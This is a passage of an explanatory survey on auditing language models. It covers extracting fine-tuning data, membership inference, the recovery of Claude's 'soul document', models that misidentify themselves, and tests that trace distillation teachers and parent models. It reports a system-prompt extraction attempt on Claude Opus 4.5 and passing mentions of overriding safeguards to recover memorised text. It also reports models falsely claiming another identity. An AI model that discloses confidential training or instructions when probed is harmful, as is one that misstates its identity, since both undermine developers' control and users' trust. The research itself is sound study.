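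The researchers found training questions word for word in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on public problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and does not explicitly train it to reproduce the questions. The model's template is a paragraph of ordinary English that ends by introducing a problem. In 100,000 samples from this template, the model usually wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer. One of the training questions it reproduced exactly was to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) and (2 + 3z).

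That match is unlikely to be chance. Even if each of the seven coefficients had only 20 plausible values, the question would have more than a billion versions. But the researchers don't say how many such matches they found, and Qwen2.5 may have seen some of the questions in pre-training.

The researchers compared the probability the model gave each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions had become more likely, some by a factor of a million, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This suggests that reinforcement learning leaves traces of its prompts in the model. But the comparison covered only training questions, so it doesn't rule out that training on mathematics made all mathematics questions more likely, including ones the model never saw.

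In another experiment, they trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems, extracted the same number of problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the extracted problems. The resulting model did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests. As before, new problems of the same type might have worked equally well.

### Memorised, or only learned?

A strict definition of memorisation compares two models. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses one that goes back to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Adapted to text, it reads

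memorisation of x = P(model produces x | x in training set) − P(model produces x | x left out)

Suppose a model trained on a particular pizza problem writes something very close to it in 30 of every 100,000 samples, and a model trained without it does so in 28. Then 28 of the 30 matches come from having learned what pizza problems look like, and only two come from the example itself. Comparing samples with the training set measures only the first rate. Measuring the second exactly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which takes far too much compute, so researchers need a substitute.

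The usual check is a *negative control*, which runs the same procedure on text the model has never seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) states that anything the procedure finds there is a false positive. Barbero and colleagues report no such control for OLMo 2, where it matters a great deal because every sample had 939,000 chances of a coincidental match.

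A high average similarity to the training data doesn't by itself show that a model is copying. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports that pictures from a new image model had an average similarity of 0.850 to their nearest training image, while real photographs kept out of training scored higher, at 0.890. These scores come from a different kind of embedding than OLMo 2's, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

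A similar test for a language model would be simple in principle and wouldn't require choosing a similarity threshold. A developer could hold back a random tenth of the fine-tuning set, train on the rest, and search the whole set for the nearest match to each of the model's outputs. If the model had learned only the general pattern, about 10% of the nearest matches would fall in the held-out tenth. Memorisation would push that share below 10%.

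Without such a test, a high embedding score may reflect either leaked information or legitimate likeness, as *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) notes about its own results. In one of its experiments, an intervention made a model reproduce less training text exactly but raised the share of outputs that were merely similar from 30.7% to 35.6%.

Long exact matches are much safer evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It criticises a study that counted runs of only five words and reported that models had memorised up to 85–90% of some novels. By that measure, GPT-4o's score for *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, yet its longest exact run in any one reply stayed at 18 words. Most of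 Barbero and colleagues' matches would fail the 50-token standard, since even a good match often has changed numbers. The questions reproduced verbatim are their best evidence of memorisation, and the similar ones may reflect both memory and imitation.

Even when a model's output exactly matches training data, the text may come from pre-training rather than fine-tuning. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full pre-training data of three base models for text the models had produced. In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much pre-training data, or more, with no prompt as they did when given the opening of a real training document. Most of the reproduced text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. An investigator who finds such text in an assistant's output has probably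 learned little about its fine-tuning.

### Membership inference

Investigators use *membership inference* to test whether a model was trained on a text they already have, whereas extraction relies on what the model happens to produce. Most membership inference methods score each text, for example by its average log-probability, on the theory that a model predicts text better if it was trained on it.

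Researchers usually report the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose each text's score is its average log-probability, and three training texts score −0.4, −0.7 and −1.2 while three unseen texts score −0.6, −1.0 and −1.5. The training text scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a training text and an unseen one, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

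Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tried to make the task easy by training each of three base models on only 200 mathematics examples, for 10 or 20 passes. They then tested whether three standard scores could separate those examples from 200 unseen ones. The first score is the loss on the answer. The second, Min-K%, uses only the answer's least probable tokens, and the third, Zlib, adjusts the loss for how much ordinary file compression can shrink the text. The table gives the AUC before this training and after 20 passes.

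| Model | Loss | Min-K% | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.63 |

The paper's headline AUC range of 0.51 to 0.65 includes scores from before the training. After training, the range was 0.54 to 0.65, and no score rose by more than about 0.04. DeepSeek-Math had an AUC of 0.65 before it had trained on any of the 200 examples, probably because the two groups of texts differed in some other way. An investigator who saw only the final 0.65 could easily mistake it for evidence that the model had memorized the examples. For comparison, the researchers cite an AUC of 0.88 for Min-K% in earlier work on detecting copyrighted books in pre-training data.

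They also tried asking the models for answers directly, sometimes showing them only 40% of the problem. The results were too noisy to use because the models mixed recitation with ordinary problem-solving.

Li and colleagues conclude that these tests are insensitive, not that the models failed to memorise. Heavier training might have given a clearer result. The models received only about 125 updates (20 passes over 200 examples in batches of 32), far fewer than in Kopiczko and colleagues' 128-pass experiment, where the model memorised its training answers almost completely. But most developers make only a few passes over their instruction data, so in that respect a real assistant should be harder to test than these models were.

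The results of the audit and the OLMo 2 extraction are compatible. An AUC depends on all the examples in the test, so it would barely change if the model reproduced one in a thousand. Extraction finds the few examples that a model has memorized best. Some examples may therefore be extractable even when a membership test fails, but extracting a few prompts doesn't make it possible to check whether any given example was in the fine-tuning data.

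### Comparing a tuned model with its base

The base model can help separate what fine-tuning added from what was there already. Isonuma and Titov (2025), in *What's New in My Data?*, use the difference to steer the writing itself. Each possible next token gets the score

s = log p(token | tuned model) − log p(token | base model)

and the program favours tokens with high scores. In the invented bread example from earlier, "Mix" had a probability of 0.5 in the tuned model and 0.01 in the base model, so it scores 3.9. This formula alone can produce nonsense. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 in the tuned model and one in a billion in the base model would score 9.2 and beat "Mix". The method therefore rules out any token whose probability in the tuned model is too far below that of the most likely one.

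The program tends to keep writing the same kind of text. If the tuning data included Japanese and Russian, it might produce only Japanese. After producing each text, an iterative version trains the base model on it, which makes Japanese less novel and Russian more likely to appear.

Isonuma and Titov tested the method on sets of 100,000 examples, mostly ordinary text with a small amount of something new. One set included ten foreign languages at 1% each, and another included toxic remarks about several groups at 0.01% per group. The method reliably found new kinds of material that random sampling tended to miss, but finding more of this material tended to mean finding fewer kinds of it. It also worked on models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect the model. This suggests that the method reveals the general character of the new data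 but little about individual examples.

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to recover exact training examples. They assume that the investigator already knows all or part of the prompt and wants the response, or the reverse. In their first attempt, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, then gave it 10,000 of the training prompts. None of its replies matched the training response exactly.

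The model had still learned a good deal. Given the correct response up to some point, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right would be 0.83⁵⁰, or about one in 11,000. One different word near the start, such as "Here's" instead of the first word of a program, changes the rest of the reply. The 83% would be more informative alongside the model's accuracy on unseen responses, since many tokens are easy to predict in any text.

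The method finds points where the tuned model's next-token prediction was uncertain, substitutes the second most likely token, and has the model continue from there. It does the same with a base model, then keeps two of the tuned model's outputs, the one most similar to the base model's outputs and the one least similar to the tuned model's other outputs. In tests on code and mathematics, with 3,000 training examples each, this improved on repeated direct prompting by an average of 10% and on an older extraction method by 6%. These gains are modest, and the method requires already knowing half of each training pair.

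### What works on closed models

None of this transfers easily to a closed service, where users can't send an empty turn. Barbero and colleagues think someone might imitate the effect of the markers in ordinary text, but they tested only open models. Comparing a tuned model with its base, as Isonuma and Titov do, requires probabilities from both. The method of Li, Wu and colleagues can work with a different base model and only the probabilities of tokens the service has just written. They found that 13 of the 14 services they checked offered these probabilities or planned to, but they ran their experiments on open models they had tuned themselves.

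Chatbots rarely repeat training data in response to standard extraction methods, according to Cooper. Researchers have sometimes recovered passages of books and news articles by overriding a model's safeguards or by fine-tuning it further through the developer's service. This text most likely comes from pre-training. It shows that closed models can memorise long passages, but not that anyone can recover the prompt-response pairs used to fine-tune them.

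### The soul document

The best public example of post-training text recovered from a closed model is a document rather than a set of training pairs. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to get the model to reveal its system message, and some replies included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss then recovered about 14,000 tokens of text on Claude's character and values and on Anthropic's aims.

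Language models often invent system messages, but the consistency of Claude's reply suggested that it had not made the text up. Weiss generated the reply ten more times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis. Improvised text rarely repeats that closely. If each token had a 99% chance of coming out the same, two 500-token passages would match less than 1% of the time. Repetition alone is not conclusive, because a model that always chooses the most probable token will also repeat an invention. But in comments on the discovery, Weiss added that some sections came out word for word even when the preceding conversation was different, and that they matched a version another user had obtained.

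Weiss sampled 20 continuations past the end of the document, which served as a rough negative control. The model's continuations had agreed closely up to that point, but these 20 had nothing in common, so the same method did not always produce stable text. One passage near the beginning also varied a good deal, which suggests that Claude had learned some parts better than others. Weiss thought memorisation was the most likely explanation for the stable text but could not rule out a "consistent hallucination".

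Stability also couldn't show where the text came from, because a hidden system message or a web page that Claude had seen many times in pre-training would have produced the same result. Anthropic settled the question within days, when Amanda Askell, who worked on the document, wrote that it was real and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL", meaning supervised learning. Askell described most of the extracted versions as "pretty faithful to the underlying document", though not always completely accurate. Anthropic did not say how often Claude had seen the text or in what form. Many repetitions would help explain why it was so much easier to recover than one prompt-response pair among millions.

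On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a full version under the name "constitution" and released it for anyone to use. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), it has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as the text Weiss recovered. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference in length doesn't mean that Weiss missed 60% of the original. Measuring the extraction's accuracy would require the version that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5.

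## Can the models it learned from be identified?

When people claim that one company has copied another's model, the most common evidence they offer is that a new assistant misidentifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude when a user asks what it is. These answers are easy to collect but have several possible causes, so researchers have looked for better evidence in a model's style and in the probabilities it assigns to other models' text.

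A model can have two kinds of ancestor: a teacher, whose text the developer uses as training examples, and a parent, whose parameters the developer trains further. Some clues point to a teacher and others to a parent, but when a model gives the wrong name for itself, the name can come from either.

### Models that give the wrong name

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) measured how often models misidentify themselves under indirect questioning. They wrote 12 prompts that hide a question about the model's name, maker or country inside a story, a puzzle or a picture, and held ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 models. Models that can't read images got only the nine text prompts. One AI model asked each question and up to three follow-ups, and another judged the answers. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, Step-3.5-Flash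 in 66% and Kimi-K2.5 in 61%. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did.

These rates come from prompts designed to cause mistakes, and a model may give a false name as part of a fictional scene. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at some point. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. The paper suggests that text from these laboratories dominates fine-tuning data. A simpler explanation for some cases is that the name probably came from the model they were built from. One of the models that named DeepSeek came from TNG, a German company that makes merged versions of DeepSeek's models. UI-TARS, which ByteDance built from Alibaba's Qwen models, named Alibaba Cloud.

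An assistant can also pick up another model's name from ordinary web text. Since late 2022, people have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, along with articles and tutorials that quote them. A base model trained on these pages learns that a phrase like "I am an AI language model" often precedes a mention of OpenAI. Unless the developer teaches it a different name, the finished assistant may also mention OpenAI when it describes itself, even if the developer never sent ChatGPT a prompt.

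Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, collected several cases that fit this explanation. Google's Gemini Pro, asked in Chinese, said it was Baidu's Wenxin. Chinese web pages about Wenxin are a more likely cause than a secret effort by Google to copy Baidu. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. The Chinese company iFlytek was accused of reselling ChatGPT after its Spark model said OpenAI had developed it and linked to OpenAI's developer site. iFlytek replied that common public datasets contained such links.

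The researchers put 77 identity questions to 27 models and found identity confusion in seven. They attributed it to hallucination rather than copying because the confused models used parts of speech in different proportions from the models they named. This argument may rule out a renamed copy of ChatGPT, but not distillation, because a developer could mix 10,000 ChatGPT answers into a million other examples without giving the new model ChatGPT's overall mix of nouns and verbs. The measure was also unstable, since some pairs of models looked alike on one set of questions and different on another.

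A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Suppose that 60% of models trained on ChatGPT's answers would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, compared with 25% of models exposed to the name only through web text. With these invented figures, the claim multiplies the odds of distillation by 0.60 / 0.25, or 2.4, which would raise a 50% probability to 71%.

A correct name is even weaker evidence of which models a model learned from, because it is so easy to teach. The Allen Institute used fewer than 300 examples to teach OLMo 3 its identity. By the time Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same statement that iFlytek had developed it. In Krishna and Jain's test, the rate of false identity claims fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. They suspect that the developers trained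 the newer versions more heavily on identity. Such training changes the name a model gives without removing anything else it learned from a teacher.

### Habits of style

Style is harder to correct than a name because it affects everything a model writes. The simplest signs are stock phrases. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted some of them in 200 answers per model to mathematics questions. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. A developer can find and remove such phrases with a search, or prevent them by giving the teacher detailed formatting instructions.

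Statistical classifiers combine thousands of weaker signs. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a classifier that told ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with 97.1% accuracy. It also reports that a model trained on another's text can inherit many of its quirks. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) report that their best ordinary classifier identified which of eight models had written a response 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. To test whether the differences went beyond surface style, they had a language model paraphrase every response, and they removed words from the beginning and end along with formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, still well above guessing, which means much of the signal lay in word choice and content.

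These classifiers identify which model wrote a text, but an investigator of distillation wants to know whose text the model learned from. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger models (two Llamas, two Mistral models and a Gemma), then tried to tell from each student's writing which model had taught it.

The obvious methods for identifying a student's teacher failed. Measures of similarity between the student's text and each teacher's did barely better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.52. Picking the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability didn't work reliably either.

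Patterns of grammar did better. "The warm loaf cools" and "a small kitchen smells" share no words, but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, verb. The researchers took the 50 most common four-word grammatical patterns in the teachers' writing, trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by them, and applied it to the students' writing. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on sequences of one to four words scored between 44% and 68%. These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives different figures for some of the same comparisons, such as 68% instead of 71% for grammar on medical summaries, but the methods rank in the same order.

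Grammar lost its advantage on Alpaca prompts, the one dataset that resembles general instruction tuning. Accuracy was 55% with grammar and 56% with word sequences. A method that is wrong nearly half the time when choosing among five models it was trained to recognize can't support an accusation.

Style also depends on more than training data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data still produced distinguishable text. A student also may not closely resemble its teacher, so a mismatch in style doesn't rule out a suspected teacher. In pairwise tests, Modarres and colleagues' classifier told three students from their teachers with 75%, 78% and nearly 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

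Conversation history can change a model's style too. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that continues another model's conversation starts to write like that model. A classifier's detection score for DeepSeek fell from 0.97 to 0.72 when DeepSeek continued a chat begun by Claude Sonnet. An investigator should therefore start a new conversation for each sample. A hidden system message with sample answers might have the same effect, and starting a new conversation wouldn't remove that message.

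### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

The newest classifiers are chatbots themselves. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed other models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for only 35% of the texts from the other eight, and the other two models did worse.

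All three wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT. This pattern matches other evidence about who trained on whose text, including Anthropic's accusations and Elon Musk's testimony in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The testimony is harder to dismiss than the accusations because it is an admission.

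A detector may name the wrong model because it can't recognize the real author and falls back on a famous name. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open-model texts attributed to Claude. For instance, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but cited few habits particular to Claude in their explanations. They cited many more for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three detectors noted the same dry wit, Opus 5.5 noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted dashes with spaces around them. The researchers also compared the texts statistically, without asking a chatbot, and found the same shift.

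Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude therefore seems real, but it could have arisen indirectly, through web pages full of Claude's writing or through a third model that had learned from Claude. The same study also shows that a model's stated name has little to do with its style. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, although K2.5 was one of the models that most often gave a false identity in Krishna and Jain's test.

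### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues measure how training changed the probability a model assigns to other models' text. If a developer trained a student model on a teacher model's outputs, the student's predictions should have improved more on new text from that teacher than on text from any other source.

The method needs the student *S* and a reference model *R*, ideally the same model before the suspected distillation. The investigator gives every candidate teacher the same set of prompts, which needn't be the ones the developer used. For each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the investigator works out the average loss per token under both models and takes the difference:

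score = loss of *y* under *R* − loss of *y* under *S*

Averaging over the prompts gives each candidate a single score, and the candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. The figures below are invented averages for two candidates.

| Candidate | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

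The student predicts B's text better than A's, since 0.60 is less than 0.90. But B's text was already easy for the reference model to predict, perhaps because B writes plainly. Training raised the student's probability for each of A's tokens by a factor of e^0.30, or about 35%, and for B's by only 11%, so the score points to A.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students. They took four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and trained each on answers by gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.3 70B, using about 1,000 questions from either s1 or a public mathematics set called OpenMathInstruct-2. They kept the 19 students that had improved on their base models, then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. They probed each student with questions from the set it had not been trained on.

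| Method | Llama students (7) | Qwen students (6) | gpt-oss students (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Student's probability alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from the reference | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Here a "Llama student" is a model taught by Llama, and the numbers show how many students' teachers the method identified correctly. Using the student's probability alone did worse than guessing, because the most predictable text kept scoring highest, whichever model had taught the student. The reference removed this bias. The method also identified all 19 teachers when the researchers used programming questions instead of mathematics.

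The signal appears early in training. In a further test, the researchers saved a small Qwen student after every 16 training examples. After 32 examples, the score identified the right teacher in all three cases. The first 16 had left the student unchanged because the training program starts with steps close to zero, so the evidence came from a single batch of 16. These conditions were ideal because the reference was the exact model from which training began and nothing else had changed in between.

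Unusual instructions to the teacher made the task harder. When Llama wrote its answers in a special format that the investigator didn't know about, the method identified the teacher of only two of four students. Showing each candidate a few of the student's answers first, so that it would imitate their format, raised this to three.

The researchers also tested the method on seven models that others had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, six by DeepSeek and one by the team behind s1. The method correctly identified R1 every time from ten candidate teachers, which included three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3.

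Accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the researchers scored only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. R1 wrote an average of 3,600 to 5,100 words per question in these tests, with fewer than 300 in the final answer. The researchers scored only the first 2,048 tokens of each response, so the successful version typically relied on reasoning alone. A student that has learned to reason at length before answering is also unlikely to give a high probability to an answer without reasoning. Final answers can be enough to identify the teacher if the student learned only from final answers, as with the seven Llama students.

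This is a serious obstacle for outsiders investigating the 2026 accusations, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic has Claude's reasoning, so it could run the test on a suspected model whose weights are public.

### Did distillation happen at all?

Picking the most likely teacher from a list assumes that the teacher is on it. If the teacher might be missing, the investigator also needs to decide whether the top score is high enough to count as evidence. Rawat and colleagues use the margin between the two highest scores. In the invented example, A leads B by 0.20. If A weren't on the list and a third candidate scored 0.06, B would lead by only 0.04, which should make the investigator suspect that the real teacher is missing.

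The researchers tested each of the 19 students with both sets of questions, once with the true teacher on the list and once without, which gave 76 cases. The teacher was on the list in half of them, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They set the threshold using some of the cases and tested it on the rest.

| True teacher | Correct, new student | Correct, new teacher |
|---|---|---|
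| gpt-oss-120b | 24 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| All | 63 of 76 (82.9%) | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |

The threshold in the middle column came from other students, including some with the same teacher, while the threshold in the last column came only from students of other teachers. The drop from 83% to 60% matters because an investigator who suspects that a new closed model was the teacher will seldom have known students of that model for setting the threshold.

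The margins differ greatly between teachers. Models that write out their reasoning left a strong signal, while Llama's was so faint that a stricter statistical test detected it in only one of seven students. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students produces false positives elsewhere. When gpt-oss was the teacher but the researchers had removed it from the list, the stricter test named the wrong model in four of six cases.

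The threshold that worked best on the 19 students classified only 15 of 28 cases correctly on the seven real R1 students. Resetting it with other R1 students raised this to 26 of 28, but this assumes the investigator already knows what R1's influence looks like.

The experiments also cover only the simplest form of distillation, in which the developer's last step is instruction tuning on the outputs of a single teacher. Many real datasets mix outputs from several teachers. Developers also have one model rewrite another's answers, and Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the model that wrote the answers, the one that rewrote them, or neither. They describe the method as needing only black-box access because it doesn't use the parameters directly, but it needs the student's log-probabilities for text the investigator chooses, which few closed services provide.

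### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. They call the results preliminary and not enough for firm conclusions.

The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. Its preview version, from November 2024, is a good reference. DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two and scored highest on both sets of questions by a wide margin, so Alibaba may have trained the final version on R1's outputs. DeepSeek's licence allows this.

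For R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview came near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model that had not been instruction-tuned. There is reason to distrust such a reference, because when the researchers tested a Llama student taught by gpt-oss against base models instead of instruction-tuned ones, the method never found the right teacher.

The researchers add a second clue specific to o1 and o3, which use unusual characters, such as typographic bullets and mathematical symbols, more often than other models do. They score two versions of each o1 answer, one with the original characters and one with plain codes in their place. If a student model has learned o1's use of these characters, the version with codes should fit it less well. Four students the researchers had trained on o1's outputs showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073 between the two scores. Most models with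 no known link to o1 had gaps close to zero, although one Gemma model reached 0.037.

R1's gap was 0.94, about thirteen times the largest among the real o1 students. This suggests that R1 learned from o1, though a gap so far outside the tested range may have another cause. R1 differs from its old reference in many ways, and one of them may be its handling of symbols. The gap also depends heavily on the reference. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.83 against GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 0.32 against the smaller gpt-oss. The researchers treat the test as a cue that needs supporting evidence.

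OpenAI never released an earlier version of gpt-oss, so the main method has no proper reference for it. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. Rawat and colleagues consider this result highly uncertain. OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss on text from o1, which may also have influenced R1 and QwQ, and this would make all of them look related. The method also underrates o1 as a candidate because o1's full reasoning is hidden. One of the paper's co-authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, and this matters because the questions include whether a rival copied OpenAI's models.

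### Descent from a base model

A model's parent can be easier to identify than its teacher, because the model starts with all of the parent's parameters and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Some of the parent's quirks remain because nothing in the fine-tuning data relates to them.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that certain items in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", made the models behave strangely. A model asked to repeat that word might say "distribute" instead. This probably happened because OpenAI built the vocabulary from one body of text and trained later models on another in which these words hardly appeared. The models had a token for each word but had never learned how to use it, so their responses depended on chance details of their early training.

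The post *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct* used these reactions to match OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models with their base models. At the time, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for both. The investigator asked each tuned model to repeat the strange word, noted which token it favoured as a reply, and looked for a base model that gave the same token an unusually high probability.

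| Tuned model | Token | Highest base model | Next highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Re | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | An | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | Go | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 390 |
| text-davinci-001 | inc | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | e | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% | 1.3 |
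| text-davinci-002 | dis | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% | 860 |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% | 580 |

Three of the matches are overwhelming. The last two also agree with public information that those models were based on code-davinci-002. That base model split its probability between "disperse" and "distribute", and each descendant concentrated it on one of them.

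The post also counts ada and babbage as matches, which is harder to justify. One reader pointed out in the comments that babbage's lead for text-davinci-001 is larger than ada's lead for text-ada-001, yet the post treats the text-davinci-001 result as a failure. The investigator also varied the prompt from model to model, and so could have picked the wording that gave the neatest result. Another reader asked for a proper count of false matches on models whose history is known. The method works only when the models share a vocabulary that includes such neglected tokens, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's response to them by mid-February 2023.

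Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test with a known rate of false alarms. It uses the order of the training data. Models memorize text seen later in training slightly better than text seen earlier, so a model's probabilities carry a faint trace of that order. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model's probabilities can't depend on the particular order used.

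The test takes a sample of texts from the parent's pre-training data, measures how probable the suspect finds each one, and checks whether the later texts tend to score higher. A reference model can again remove the effect of some texts being easier than others. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of texts and *d* is the difference between a text's place in the training order and its place when ranked from least to most probable. Suppose five texts came in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their ranks by probability are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Eight of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least as high, which makes the chance of a false alarm 6.7%. Real correlations are far smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the samples are far larger. With a million texts, a correlation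 of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero.

The researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of OLMo and of Pythia, another family of models with public training data. In all but six cases, the chance of a correlation this strong in an unrelated model was at most one in 100 million. Some of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. One widely used version was described as trained on data with the duplicates removed, but its test results matched the order of the data that still contained them.

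The test requires the parent model's training data in its original order. Anyone can get this for Pythia and OLMo, but for most models only the developer has it. The developer could use the test to check whether a competitor's product is based on its weights. The suspect model's log-probabilities help but aren't essential, because the test also gave strong results with log-probabilities estimated from the tokens the model generated.

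They also developed two versions for cases where the investigator has some text but can't query the model that wrote it. One searches the text for phrases shared with the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results. The other can work with a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the parent model's training several times with the data reshuffled. The researchers tested this version mostly on very small models, and it stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

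When the suspect model's weights are public, an investigator can also examine its internals. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns that go with refusing a request. The method matched all 76 derived models to the correct base family out of six, even after their makers had merged them with other models or compressed them. Eight models with separate origins had almost no similarity to one another. Identifying the parent also helps an investigator search for a teacher, because the parent is the reference model that Rawat and colleagues' method requires.

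## Can the size and mixture of a hidden dataset be estimated?

An investigator who has identified a model's parent and likely teacher still doesn't know how many examples the developer used, or what share were code, mathematics or chat. Researchers have made more progress on estimating the mixture than the size, although most of their work concerns pre-training data.

### Counting what a model writes

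The simplest way to estimate a mixture is to let the model write freely and measure what share of its output falls into each domain, such as web pages, books or code. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) give a model prompts that don't push it towards any subject, then sort the output with a small classifier trained on 5,000 documents from each domain. Finally, they correct the estimate using the errors the classifier makes on documents whose domain is known.

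Suppose there are only two domains, code and chat. The classifier correctly labels 90% of code as code, but it also labels 10% of chat as code. Given the model's output, it labels 34% as code. If the true share of code is *p*, then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.34

which gives *p* = 0.24 / 0.8, or 30%. The 0.8 is the difference between the classifier's two rates. A classifier that could barely tell the domains apart might have rates of 55% and 45%. The correction would then divide by 0.1, and an error of one point in the count would become an error of ten points in the estimate. With more domains, the method solves the same kind of equation for all the shares at once, requiring that none is negative and that they add up to 100%.

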